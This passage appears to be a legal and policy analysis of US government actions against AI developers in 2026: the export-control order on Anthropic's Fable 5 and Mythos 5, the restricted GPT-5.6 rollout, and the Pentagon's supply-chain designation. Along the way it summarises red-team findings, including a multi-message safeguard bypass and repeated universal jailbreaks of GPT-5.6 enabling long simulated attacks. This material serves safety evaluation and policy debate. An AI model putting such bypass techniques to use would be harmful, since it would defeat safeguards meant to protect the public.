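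Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could discover it. The bypass in the invented dispute would score low on the first criterion, because free tools can already be used to attack the same old software. It might score higher on effort, since it needs only a dozen harmless-looking messages. On 12 June, such a scale would have given Amodei and the officials more precise terms for their argument, but someone would still have had to assign the score.

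### How a limit on access produced a fix

Commerce claimed authority over who could receive the models. The published passages of the 12 June letter contain no instruction to change a safeguard, and Anthropic said the letter did not explain the concern in detail. The shutdown created the pressure to make changes, because Anthropic had lost its newest product while preparing to go public and the order had no end date. Fortune reported that officials told the company the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns. Anthropic then had to keep offering changes until the officials were satisfied.

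This vagueness suited the government in some ways. Officials did not have to design a remedy or defend it in writing, and they could settle for less than they had reportedly demanded. They had earlier wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, but they accepted a filter that stops one technique almost every time. The vagueness also left Anthropic without a standard it could use to show that it had done enough. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying of the company in September, "They've done what we asked", but no published document lists what he asked for.

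The order may have affected the safeguards less than this sequence suggests. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass before the government stepped in, and Anthropic regularly updates its classifiers, so it might well have blocked the technique anyway, probably with Fable still on sale. The promises to officials more clearly resulted from the negotiations, though Anthropic presents some of them as an extension of earlier work with the government.

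### Kessler's testimony and the senators' questions

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), did not mention Anthropic, but members asked about the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval.

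Other parts of the government took part informally. Treasury and White House officials joined the calls with Amodei, and a White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. But no other department had to examine the legal basis or sign off on the letter.

Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. CAISI, which has no power to issue orders, may therefore supply the assessment behind an order from another part of the department. Nobody has published what CAISI concluded before 12 June.

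Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who stayed outside the process in Trump's executive order now knew it. That reply is hard to reconcile with a voluntary review. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide standards. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies.

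The five Democratic senators who asked about an appeal process on 3 August also asked for the legal authority behind any "stipulated modifications" to a model, including those that officials sought informally under threat of export controls (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked how the administration records such requests under the laws on public records and agency procedure. If officials did ask Anthropic for the new classifier, they seem to have done so in meetings, without publishing an order to change the model that a court could review.

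## Contesting an export-control order

Anthropic negotiated an end to the June 2026 export-control order and did not sue. Several specialists doubted that the order was lawful, but no judge has ruled on it. The question still matters to other developers because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement without conceding that he lacked the power to impose it. A company contesting a similar letter would have to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded the export statute, and Congress has closed the usual way of making that argument in court.

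### The statute and the rule that Lutnick cited

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. These list the items that need a licence for particular destinations and restrict some other exports based on who might receive the item or how they might use it.

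BIS publishes most of its restrictions, but an is-informed letter binds one company immediately and in private. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers. Lutnick used one to cover every foreign person in the world, which Just Security called unprecedented.

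He cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code, covers emerging technologies, which the government is supposed to control in two stages. The president begins by working with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already on other control lists. Officials must consider what foreign countries are developing, whether controls would work and how they would affect American research, and must allow public comment. The commerce secretary then controls exports of the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The secretary can use interim controls, and Congress gave the is-informed letter as an example.

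The government is not known to have identified frontier models in this way. In their June letter to Lutnick, the four House members asked whether he had followed the process and, if not, on what basis he had bypassed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If he did bypass it, this provision gives the order weak support, because even an interim control has to apply to a technology that officials have already identified. Commerce could reply that an interim control is little use in an emergency if it has to wait for public comment. That may be a good reason to amend the statute, but the current text still requires officials to identify the technology first.

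The other provision is a BIS rule, section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets the agency require a licence for specified exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. But the firm knew of no earlier case in which BIS had used the rule to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

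The mismatch had practical effects. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Commerce might answer that only a worldwide requirement would stop spies, because they disguise their location and work through companies in friendly countries. But the same reasoning would justify worldwide controls on almost anything a foreign intelligence service might want.

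### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions apply only if there is an export, a re-export or a transfer. Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a fault in a program. Her prompt goes to Anthropic's servers, and the model's reply comes back as text. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the servers, although anyone who obtained them could run the model without Anthropic.

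The regulations define an export partly as sending or taking an item out of the United States. In the Toronto example, only the model's answer has left the country. If the same engineer worked in Boston, nothing would have left the country, and Commerce would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat with a model is probably not a release of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat Fable's replies as a release, because users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. If that is right, Commerce had no authority over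 foreign customers inside the United States, though it could still control Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and the industry has relied on them heavily.

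In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered such use. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because it shows what one chamber thought eight years after Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove a doubt.

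The export rules' treatment of ordinary software also weakens Commerce's case. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and people can read, but excludes object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, but BIS does not treat that possibility as a release. Fable's users receive even less than object code, because they get neither kind of code.

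Commerce's most promising reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The argument has some force because a model's answers carry some of its skill, whereas a payroll program's output is little help in building another payroll program. The Harvard essay responds that distillation resembles reverse engineering from object code, which is also slow and imperfect and which BIS does not regulate.

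Distillation takes enormous numbers of queries, so the risk of it would more naturally justify limiting heavy users than banning the engineer in Toronto. Anthropic's new filter did not address that risk either, since anyone could still copy the model through its ordinary answers about as easily as before. Commerce could reply that it had only decided to stop requiring a licence and that access was still an export, but it would then be claiming authority over every foreign user of every comparable American model.

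Anthropic might have relied on section 734.7, the exception for published software. The exception seems a poor fit, although the Harvard essay calls it a plausible way to avoid the order. Anyone could pay to use Fable 5, but nobody outside the company could download it, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. A developer that had released its weights for anyone to copy would have a much better claim to the exception.

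### How much of the order the law could support

On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that Commerce had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". He distinguished three things the government might be trying to control. The strength of the legal case depends on which of them it chooses.

| What Commerce treats as the export | Foreign persons it could cover | Main weakness |
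|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic employees with access to the weights, and anyone given a copy | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Users who receive information needed for a controlled item | Lutnick named the models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | All users | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

Controlling the weights is the easiest approach to defend, but Rozenshtein warned that it could shut out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The argument for controlling answers relies on the legal definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If BIS controls a piece of attack software, instructions for building it could also be controlled technology. An answer reaches the user, so Anthropic has clearly released it.

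The published letter made this argument harder to use. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick did not say which controlled items the answers would help someone build, an omission Mayer Brown also noticed. The essay also objects that an answer nobody has requested yet is only potential access. A letter that covered only working attack code and named the controlled software might have avoided both objections.

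Even then, Commerce would have had to explain why it restricted harmless answers too. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce could justify a complete ban only as prevention, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. In a legal dispute on this theory, the parties would therefore be arguing about the security finding again.

Commerce may have had a better tool for addressing its stated worry about spies. A BIS rule that took effect in 2021 extended restrictions to both exports to military-intelligence users and activities by Americans that support those users. Running a model for a Chinese intelligence unit looks more like support than like shipping an item, so the rule might apply even if answering a prompt is not an export. But it would cover only the users and countries that BIS is worried about, so it could not have justified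 cutting off Anthropic's customers in Toronto.

The Harvard essay offers the most persuasive published reading on remote access, partly because it addresses the letter's actual text. Just Security's piece, also written before the letter was published, did not discuss whether access is an export. It speculated that Commerce was using its better-known power over weapons of mass destruction, and its main concern was that the department had not publicly explained the threat or what would end the restriction.

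### Applying for a licence and appealing inside Commerce

Under the letter, Anthropic had to apply for a licence through BIS's online portal and mention the letter in its application, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). For an emerging technology, section 4817 applies the review procedure in a 1995 executive order, under which several departments examine the application. Officials have up to 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the president. The commerce secretary must also consider what the director of national intelligence reports about the threat.

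If the departments disagree about a licence for an emerging technology, their joint committee can decide by majority vote. Commerce could impose the licence requirement alone, but it might need the other departments' support to grant a licence. Lutnick could withdraw the requirement with another letter, as he eventually did. Persuading him was therefore faster for Anthropic than applying for a licence.

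A formal application still has the advantage that, under BIS's long-standing licensing rules, officials who intend to refuse it must notify the applicant and explain why, in as much detail as national security allows. They must also identify any changes to the application that would make them reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond, and the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS changes its mind.

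Such a notice could help the developer in the invented dispute. Officials might write that they would reconsider if the developer added the conversation-wide filter. The developer could then reply with its tests on current software, or offer to leave the filter off only for hospital security staff whose identity it had checked. Anthropic received no comparable document with the June letter, and there is no public sign that it ever applied for a licence.

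An unsuccessful applicant can appeal under *15 CFR Part 756*. As these rules have long stood, a person directly harmed by an action of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has 45 days to appeal in writing to the under secretary who heads the bureau. The under secretary may choose to hold an informal hearing, and his decision is final within the department. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he agrees to suspend it. The main actions that can't be appealed this way are regulations themselves, penalties and other enforcement orders, and decisions about BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations.

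None of those exclusions covers an is-informed letter, so Anthropic could probably have appealed until 27 July. But the appeal would have gone to Jeffrey Kessler, who reports to Lutnick, and Lutnick had signed the letter. An appeal might still have helped Anthropic by putting its evidence on file and forcing the department to answer it.

### What a court could still decide

Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts most of what Commerce does under the Export Control Reform Act from the main parts of the APA, including the duty to invite public comment on new rules and the sections that let companies sue. ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, wrote that licensing decisions under an older export law with a similar exemption were "final and unreviewable".

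A developer's most natural complaint is that officials ignored its test results, but a judge generally can't set aside an export-control order on that ground, even if the officials made an obvious mistake about the evidence.

Courts will still hear a claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but they seldom uphold one. In *Federal Express Corp. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx argued that BIS had exceeded its authority under the export statute by penalising carriers that did not know a parcel broke the rules. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the claim despite the APA exemption but ruled for the government, because a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, decided the same month, the court refused on similar grounds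 to suspend BIS's blacklisting of a Chinese textile company.

This standard makes the argument about remote access much harder to win. Under the APA, judges would decide for themselves what "export" and "release" mean, and Anthropic would have a good chance of winning. In an *ultra vires* case, it would have to show that Commerce's reading was plainly wrong. BIS's old opinions help, but they are not a statutory prohibition. The argument about the missing identification process looks more promising, because section 4817 makes that process a condition of the control. Even if a court accepted this argument, Commerce could rely on the military-intelligence rule instead, so Anthropic would have to defeat both grounds.

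Section 4817 contains one express prohibition that might apply. The secretary "may not control" technology that section 1702(b) of the law on emergency economic powers protects. That section protects "informational materials", such as publications and films, from certain government restrictions. The Harvard essay says the export regulations lack this protection, but section 4817 incorporates it for controls on emerging technologies. This is the kind of specific prohibition that the court in the Federal Express case wanted. It is much less clear whether a model or its answers count as informational material, and the protection excludes some material that export law already controls.

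The APA exemption does not stop a company from bringing constitutional claims, such as a claim that the government took its property without due process. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The appeals court could not review his security decision, but it held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. A developer could ask for the same. In an emergency the government can often act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards, so the claim would be stronger against a restriction that had lasted for months than against one just imposed. Winning would give the developer access to the evidence but might not let it resume selling the model.

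A free-speech claim could achieve more, but the law is unsettled. In the 1990s, researchers and campaigners challenged export licensing of encryption software. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that one licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech, partly because officials had too much discretion and applicants could not adequately challenge their decisions in court. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, the policy debates after those lawsuits settled that the government can control intangible code.

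The mathematician in *Bernstein* wanted to publish code he had written, but Fable generates its answers for each user, and lawyers disagree about whose speech those answers are, if anyone's. Customers might do better to claim a right to receive information. The government would reply that it had restricted a hacking tool for what it does, not for any idea it expresses, and judges tend to give such arguments weight when national security is involved.

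A company could also defy the letter and raise its objections in penalty proceedings, since the Act preserves a formal hearing before Commerce can impose a civil fine. Hardly any company would take that risk, because wilful violations are crimes for which an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years.

### Legion's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers filed the only known lawsuit over the order. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that some of Legion's software developers were Canadians working in Canada, and that Lutnick was among the defendants.

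Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its product. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by the Export Control Reform Act and the law on emergency economic powers, and violated the APA. The Harvard essay adds that the complaint included the argument about informational materials. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

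The exemption in section 4821 would have been an obstacle to the APA claim. Legion could have answered that the exemption covers only what Commerce does "under" the export statute, and so does not cover an order the statute does not authorize. A judge would probably have treated this argument as the *ultra vires* claim in another form and applied the same demanding test.

As a customer, Legion also had to show that the government had caused its loss. This was harder to show for its American staff, because Lutnick had not forbidden Anthropic to serve them and Anthropic had shut the models down for everyone. The developers in Canada had a stronger case because they were foreign persons abroad, so the order covered them directly. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and a company has to prove irreparable harm to get a preliminary injunction.

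Anthropic did not join the case. Its spokesperson said the company was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was already fighting the government in two courts over its supply-chain-risk designation, and it had a good chance of getting Fable back sooner through talks.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful, or on whether its withdrawal had left the court nothing to remedy, which would have made the case moot.

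If Legion had continued its case, the government would almost certainly have argued that the case was moot. Legion would have had a credible reply, because a defendant cannot normally end a case by stopping the disputed conduct while remaining free to resume it, and Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the requirement back. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which referred to the risks that the models "now presented", so he was relying on changed circumstances rather than doubts about his authority. Courts also make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for a full case, and this order lasted 18 days. To use that exception, Legion would have had to show that it was likely to suffer again itself.

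### Whether Commerce can require a particular fix

The powers Lutnick cited concern exports, re-exports and transfers. They do not authorise Commerce to tell a developer how to build a model for American customers. In the hypothetical dispute, if remote access counts as an export, BIS could refuse to let the developer serve foreigners until it added the conversation-wide filter. The developer could respond by launching only in the United States, without the filter, if it could reliably check who its users were.

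A fix can become binding once the developer accepts a licence. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and section 4819 makes it unlawful not to do what a licence requires. If the developer accepted a licence on condition that it kept the filter running, removing the filter would be an offence. The developer could avoid this by giving up its foreign customers and foreign staff, but few large AI companies could do without them.

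Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic and relied on the company's commitments instead of licence conditions. If Anthropic broke a commitment, he could restore the requirement, whereas breaching a licence condition would itself have been an offence.

Commerce could also set conditions for the whole industry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds in a temporary category for newly restricted items. Section 4817 lets the secretary write exceptions into such regulations, so BIS could exempt models whose safeguards passed a stated test. A developer would then know before release which mitigation would exempt its model from the licence requirement. It could still choose not to make the change, and an attacker who was an American citizen could still use the unfixed model.

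## The request to limit the release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after Anthropic received a signed letter, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials had asked it to. Anthropic could at least have challenged the letter, but the request to OpenAI is not known to have been based on a legal order.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. The series consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that the request came from the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke on 24 June to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

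On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to all three models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. OpenAI expected a general release within weeks, and it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials approved the partners, which the announcement does not mention. It also reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected to need approval for each customer. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) gives OpenAI's milder description, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. Nobody has published the criteria or said whether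 officials turned any company down. The partners were all based in the United States, but their overseas staff could also use the models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*.

The request changed the launch. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said it replaced the "open access launch we were planning on". The restriction lasted 13 days. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models after further testing by CAISI. OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company announced that night that it would release the models on 9 July, and it did.

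A White House official disputed the term "green light", saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Reuters could not immediately verify the reported approval, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*.

### Whether there was a finding or a fix

No American finding about GPT-5.6 is publicly known, and OpenAI's announcement mentions none. Axios's source said that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) relays a report that officials also wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before foreign governments and criminals got access. On either account, the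 limited release was itself the mitigation, since it restricted who could use the model and when.

These reasons apply more to Sol than to the two cheaper models. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which it was already selling, although it reported stronger hacking skills in all three new models.

Altman said after the release that OpenAI had made "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Neither he nor the government is known to have said what the changes were. They could have involved the safeguards, the list of customers or the launch plan.

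OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models, describes fixes that followed outside tests. Four private firms began attacking the safeguards on 3 June, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. OpenAI's own automated attacks also produced a universal jailbreak. With this jailbreak, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark before OpenAI's fixes and none afterwards.

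The UK's AI Security Institute got further, finding universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long attacks. OpenAI worked to block the techniques the testers reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. It also found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

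The British results make it hard to tell what standard American officials were applying. Commerce forced Fable 5 off the market over a narrow bypass, although Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak in it. GPT-5.6 went on general sale even though British testers had repeatedly broken its safeguards and expected to do so again. One possible explanation is that the British testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and how its filters classified each message, which ordinary attackers cannot. American officials may also have considered Anthropic's models more dangerous, but they have not published any such comparison.

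### Why a request is hard to contest

Suppose an official in the invented dispute phones the developer and asks it to postpone the launch until it has added the conversation-wide filter. If the developer agrees, despite thinking the filter is a mistake, it would have trouble finding anything to challenge.

A request imposes no legal duty, so it is very probably not final agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The government could cite its statement about GPT-5.6 that it neither requires nor grants permission. The request also may not have come from an agency, because the APA does not cover the president or White House staff whose only function is to advise him. The developer would have to show that the office that made the request has its own authority, or that Commerce actually made the decision.

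A request made by phone is also harder to prove than a formal order, which has a date, a signature and usually a cited statute. A call may leave only the participants' notes, and they may remember it differently, as happened with the calls to Anthropic on 12 June. A developer that brings a constitutional claim has a better chance of obtaining officials' messages, but normally only after a judge has found its allegations plausible without them.

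A legal challenge also requires someone willing to sue. OpenAI had the clearest injury but little to gain from suing, because it got its general release sooner than almost any court could have ruled. It was also helping the administration design the process for its future models and preparing to sell shares to the public. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising a Politico report, reported that companies were wary even of asking the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. An adviser to several large developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

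### When pressure becomes coercion

Most of the law on informal government pressure comes from the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Officials may criticise a company, try to persuade it or ask it for a favour, but they may not threaten to punish it unless it suppresses speech on their behalf.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban books, but its letters thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. One distributor withdrew the listed titles, and a police officer would visit to check what he had done. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The suit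 was brought by four publishers, not by the distributor who had complied. This is encouraging for an AI company's customers, who may be more willing to sue than the company is.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it. She had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that could reasonably be understood, in context, as a threat of adverse government action made to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the remarks as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

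OpenAI's circumstances partly fit this description. Commerce claimed the power to cut off a model's foreign users and had used it against a competitor, Anthropic, two weeks earlier. The industry was clearly nervous. But no published account describes an official threatening OpenAI with consequences if it refused, and Axios's source said that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic. A later developer would have stronger evidence of a threat, because the head of BIS told Congress on 14 July that his agency had "tools" for restricting models whose developers stayed outside the review process.

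Customers would face the same obstacle as the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users who sued over federal pressure on platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing (the legal right to bring a claim) to seek a preliminary injunction. They had to show that officials had probably caused the restrictions on their posts and would probably cause more. This was difficult because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the pressure was coercive.

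A company shut out of GPT-5.6 would find causation easier to prove because OpenAI said in writing why it had limited access. After 9 July, the company would find the risk of repetition harder to show, unless officials had made a similar request about another model it planned to use.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

These cases involved books, advocacy and social-media posts, which are all speech. If releasing a model is not speech, the cases may not help the developer. It would then have to argue that officials lacked legal authority, with no order to challenge.

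A developer would argue that it decides in training how the model answers, much as an editor decides what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, though Justice Barrett, writing separately, questioned whether that would hold if an AI system did the selecting. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. No higher court has settled the question.

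The argument also depends on what officials ask for. A request to delay the whole model looks like a restriction on a product, while the filter requested in the invented dispute is closer to content regulation because it would stop the model from giving certain answers. But those answers are working attack code, which a judge would probably see more as a tool than as an opinion.

*Vullo* may help a developer even if releasing a model isn't speech. Selling insurance isn't speech either, but the regulator's alleged purpose was to punish the NRA for its views. A developer could similarly argue that officials had delayed its model because of something its executives had said. Nothing public suggests that this happened to OpenAI, and a company that had openly quarrelled with the administration would have a stronger claim.

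Even a developer that won in court might not gain much. The court could forbid officials to make threats, but Commerce could still use any export power it lawfully has. If it did, the developer would be contesting a formal order, with the same difficulties that Anthropic would have faced.

### Licensing in fact

Critics claim that no sensible company would now release a model as capable as GPT-5.6 without the administration's agreement. They don't claim that OpenAI needed a licence in the legal sense, which is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful.

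On the day of the limited release, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June executive order's supposedly voluntary testing was really involuntary preapproval. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. The unexplained difference between the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 supports that second claim.

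Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress considers the order against Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer, so officials no longer have to make explicit threats. He accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president taking such action alone and in secret.

The White House says that all testing and meetings are voluntary, and points to the executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. OpenAI also described its participation as voluntary. It had its own reasons for caution, since its testers planned two more weeks of attacks on the safeguards. It criticised the process in public and still got its general release. But OpenAI had said it planned an open launch, so its own caution does not explain why access was limited to about 20 companies.

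Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 came out, with no reported request to hold them back. If this was licensing, it applied to very few models, and some critics overstated its reach. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, said in late June that there was an "almost complete moratorium" on new releases. *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) did report in June that officials had also asked Meta to submit its models for review.

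OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with both accounts, because it would have waited for the tests to finish whether it was cooperating willingly or out of fear. Other evidence could distinguish between the two accounts.

| Evidence | Would suggest licensing in fact | Would suggest a voluntary process |
|---|---|---|
| A developer of a comparable model refuses a request | Officials penalise it, though they have learned nothing new about the risk | It releases the model and nothing happens |
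| Records of the June calls | Officials linked refusal to export controls or lost contracts | Officials said that OpenAI was free to decline |
| The list of partners | OpenAI dropped every company that officials objected to | OpenAI admitted some of them anyway |
| The choice of 9 July | OpenAI set the date only after officials agreed | OpenAI had set the date and would have kept to it |

A refusal would be the most informative evidence, but none is publicly known. The records could prove a threat more easily than rule one out, because everyone on those calls knew what had just happened to Anthropic and could have understood a threat without hearing it stated.

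Later launches have not settled the argument. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, and Google announced Gemini 4 on 30 September with restricted initial access. Neither company is publicly known to have limited access at the government's request. OpenAI had reason to do so without a request, because it had rated Astra at the highest cyber risk level in its own framework. But both launches came after officials had finished the unpublished August framework, so officials could have made a similar request without anyone outside the process knowing.

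## Excluding a developer from government contracts

The federal government both tests and buys AI models, so it can pressure a developer by refusing to buy. It did this to Anthropic in February 2026, more than three months before the export-control order. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on how the military could use its model, Claude. Although the dispute didn't involve a security finding, it is relevant to developers that refuse to fix one, because it tested how far the government can go in excluding a developer and what the developer can do about it.

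### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a version with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. That policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

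In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

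On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would issue a supply-chain-risk designation, which labels a supplier a security risk and can exclude it from federal contracts. He also mentioned using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his statement would have barred even a caterer at an army base from using Claude.

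Anthropic then received two designation letters on 4 March, dated the day before, that relied on different statutes. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 2 March Michael had written the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### The two statutes

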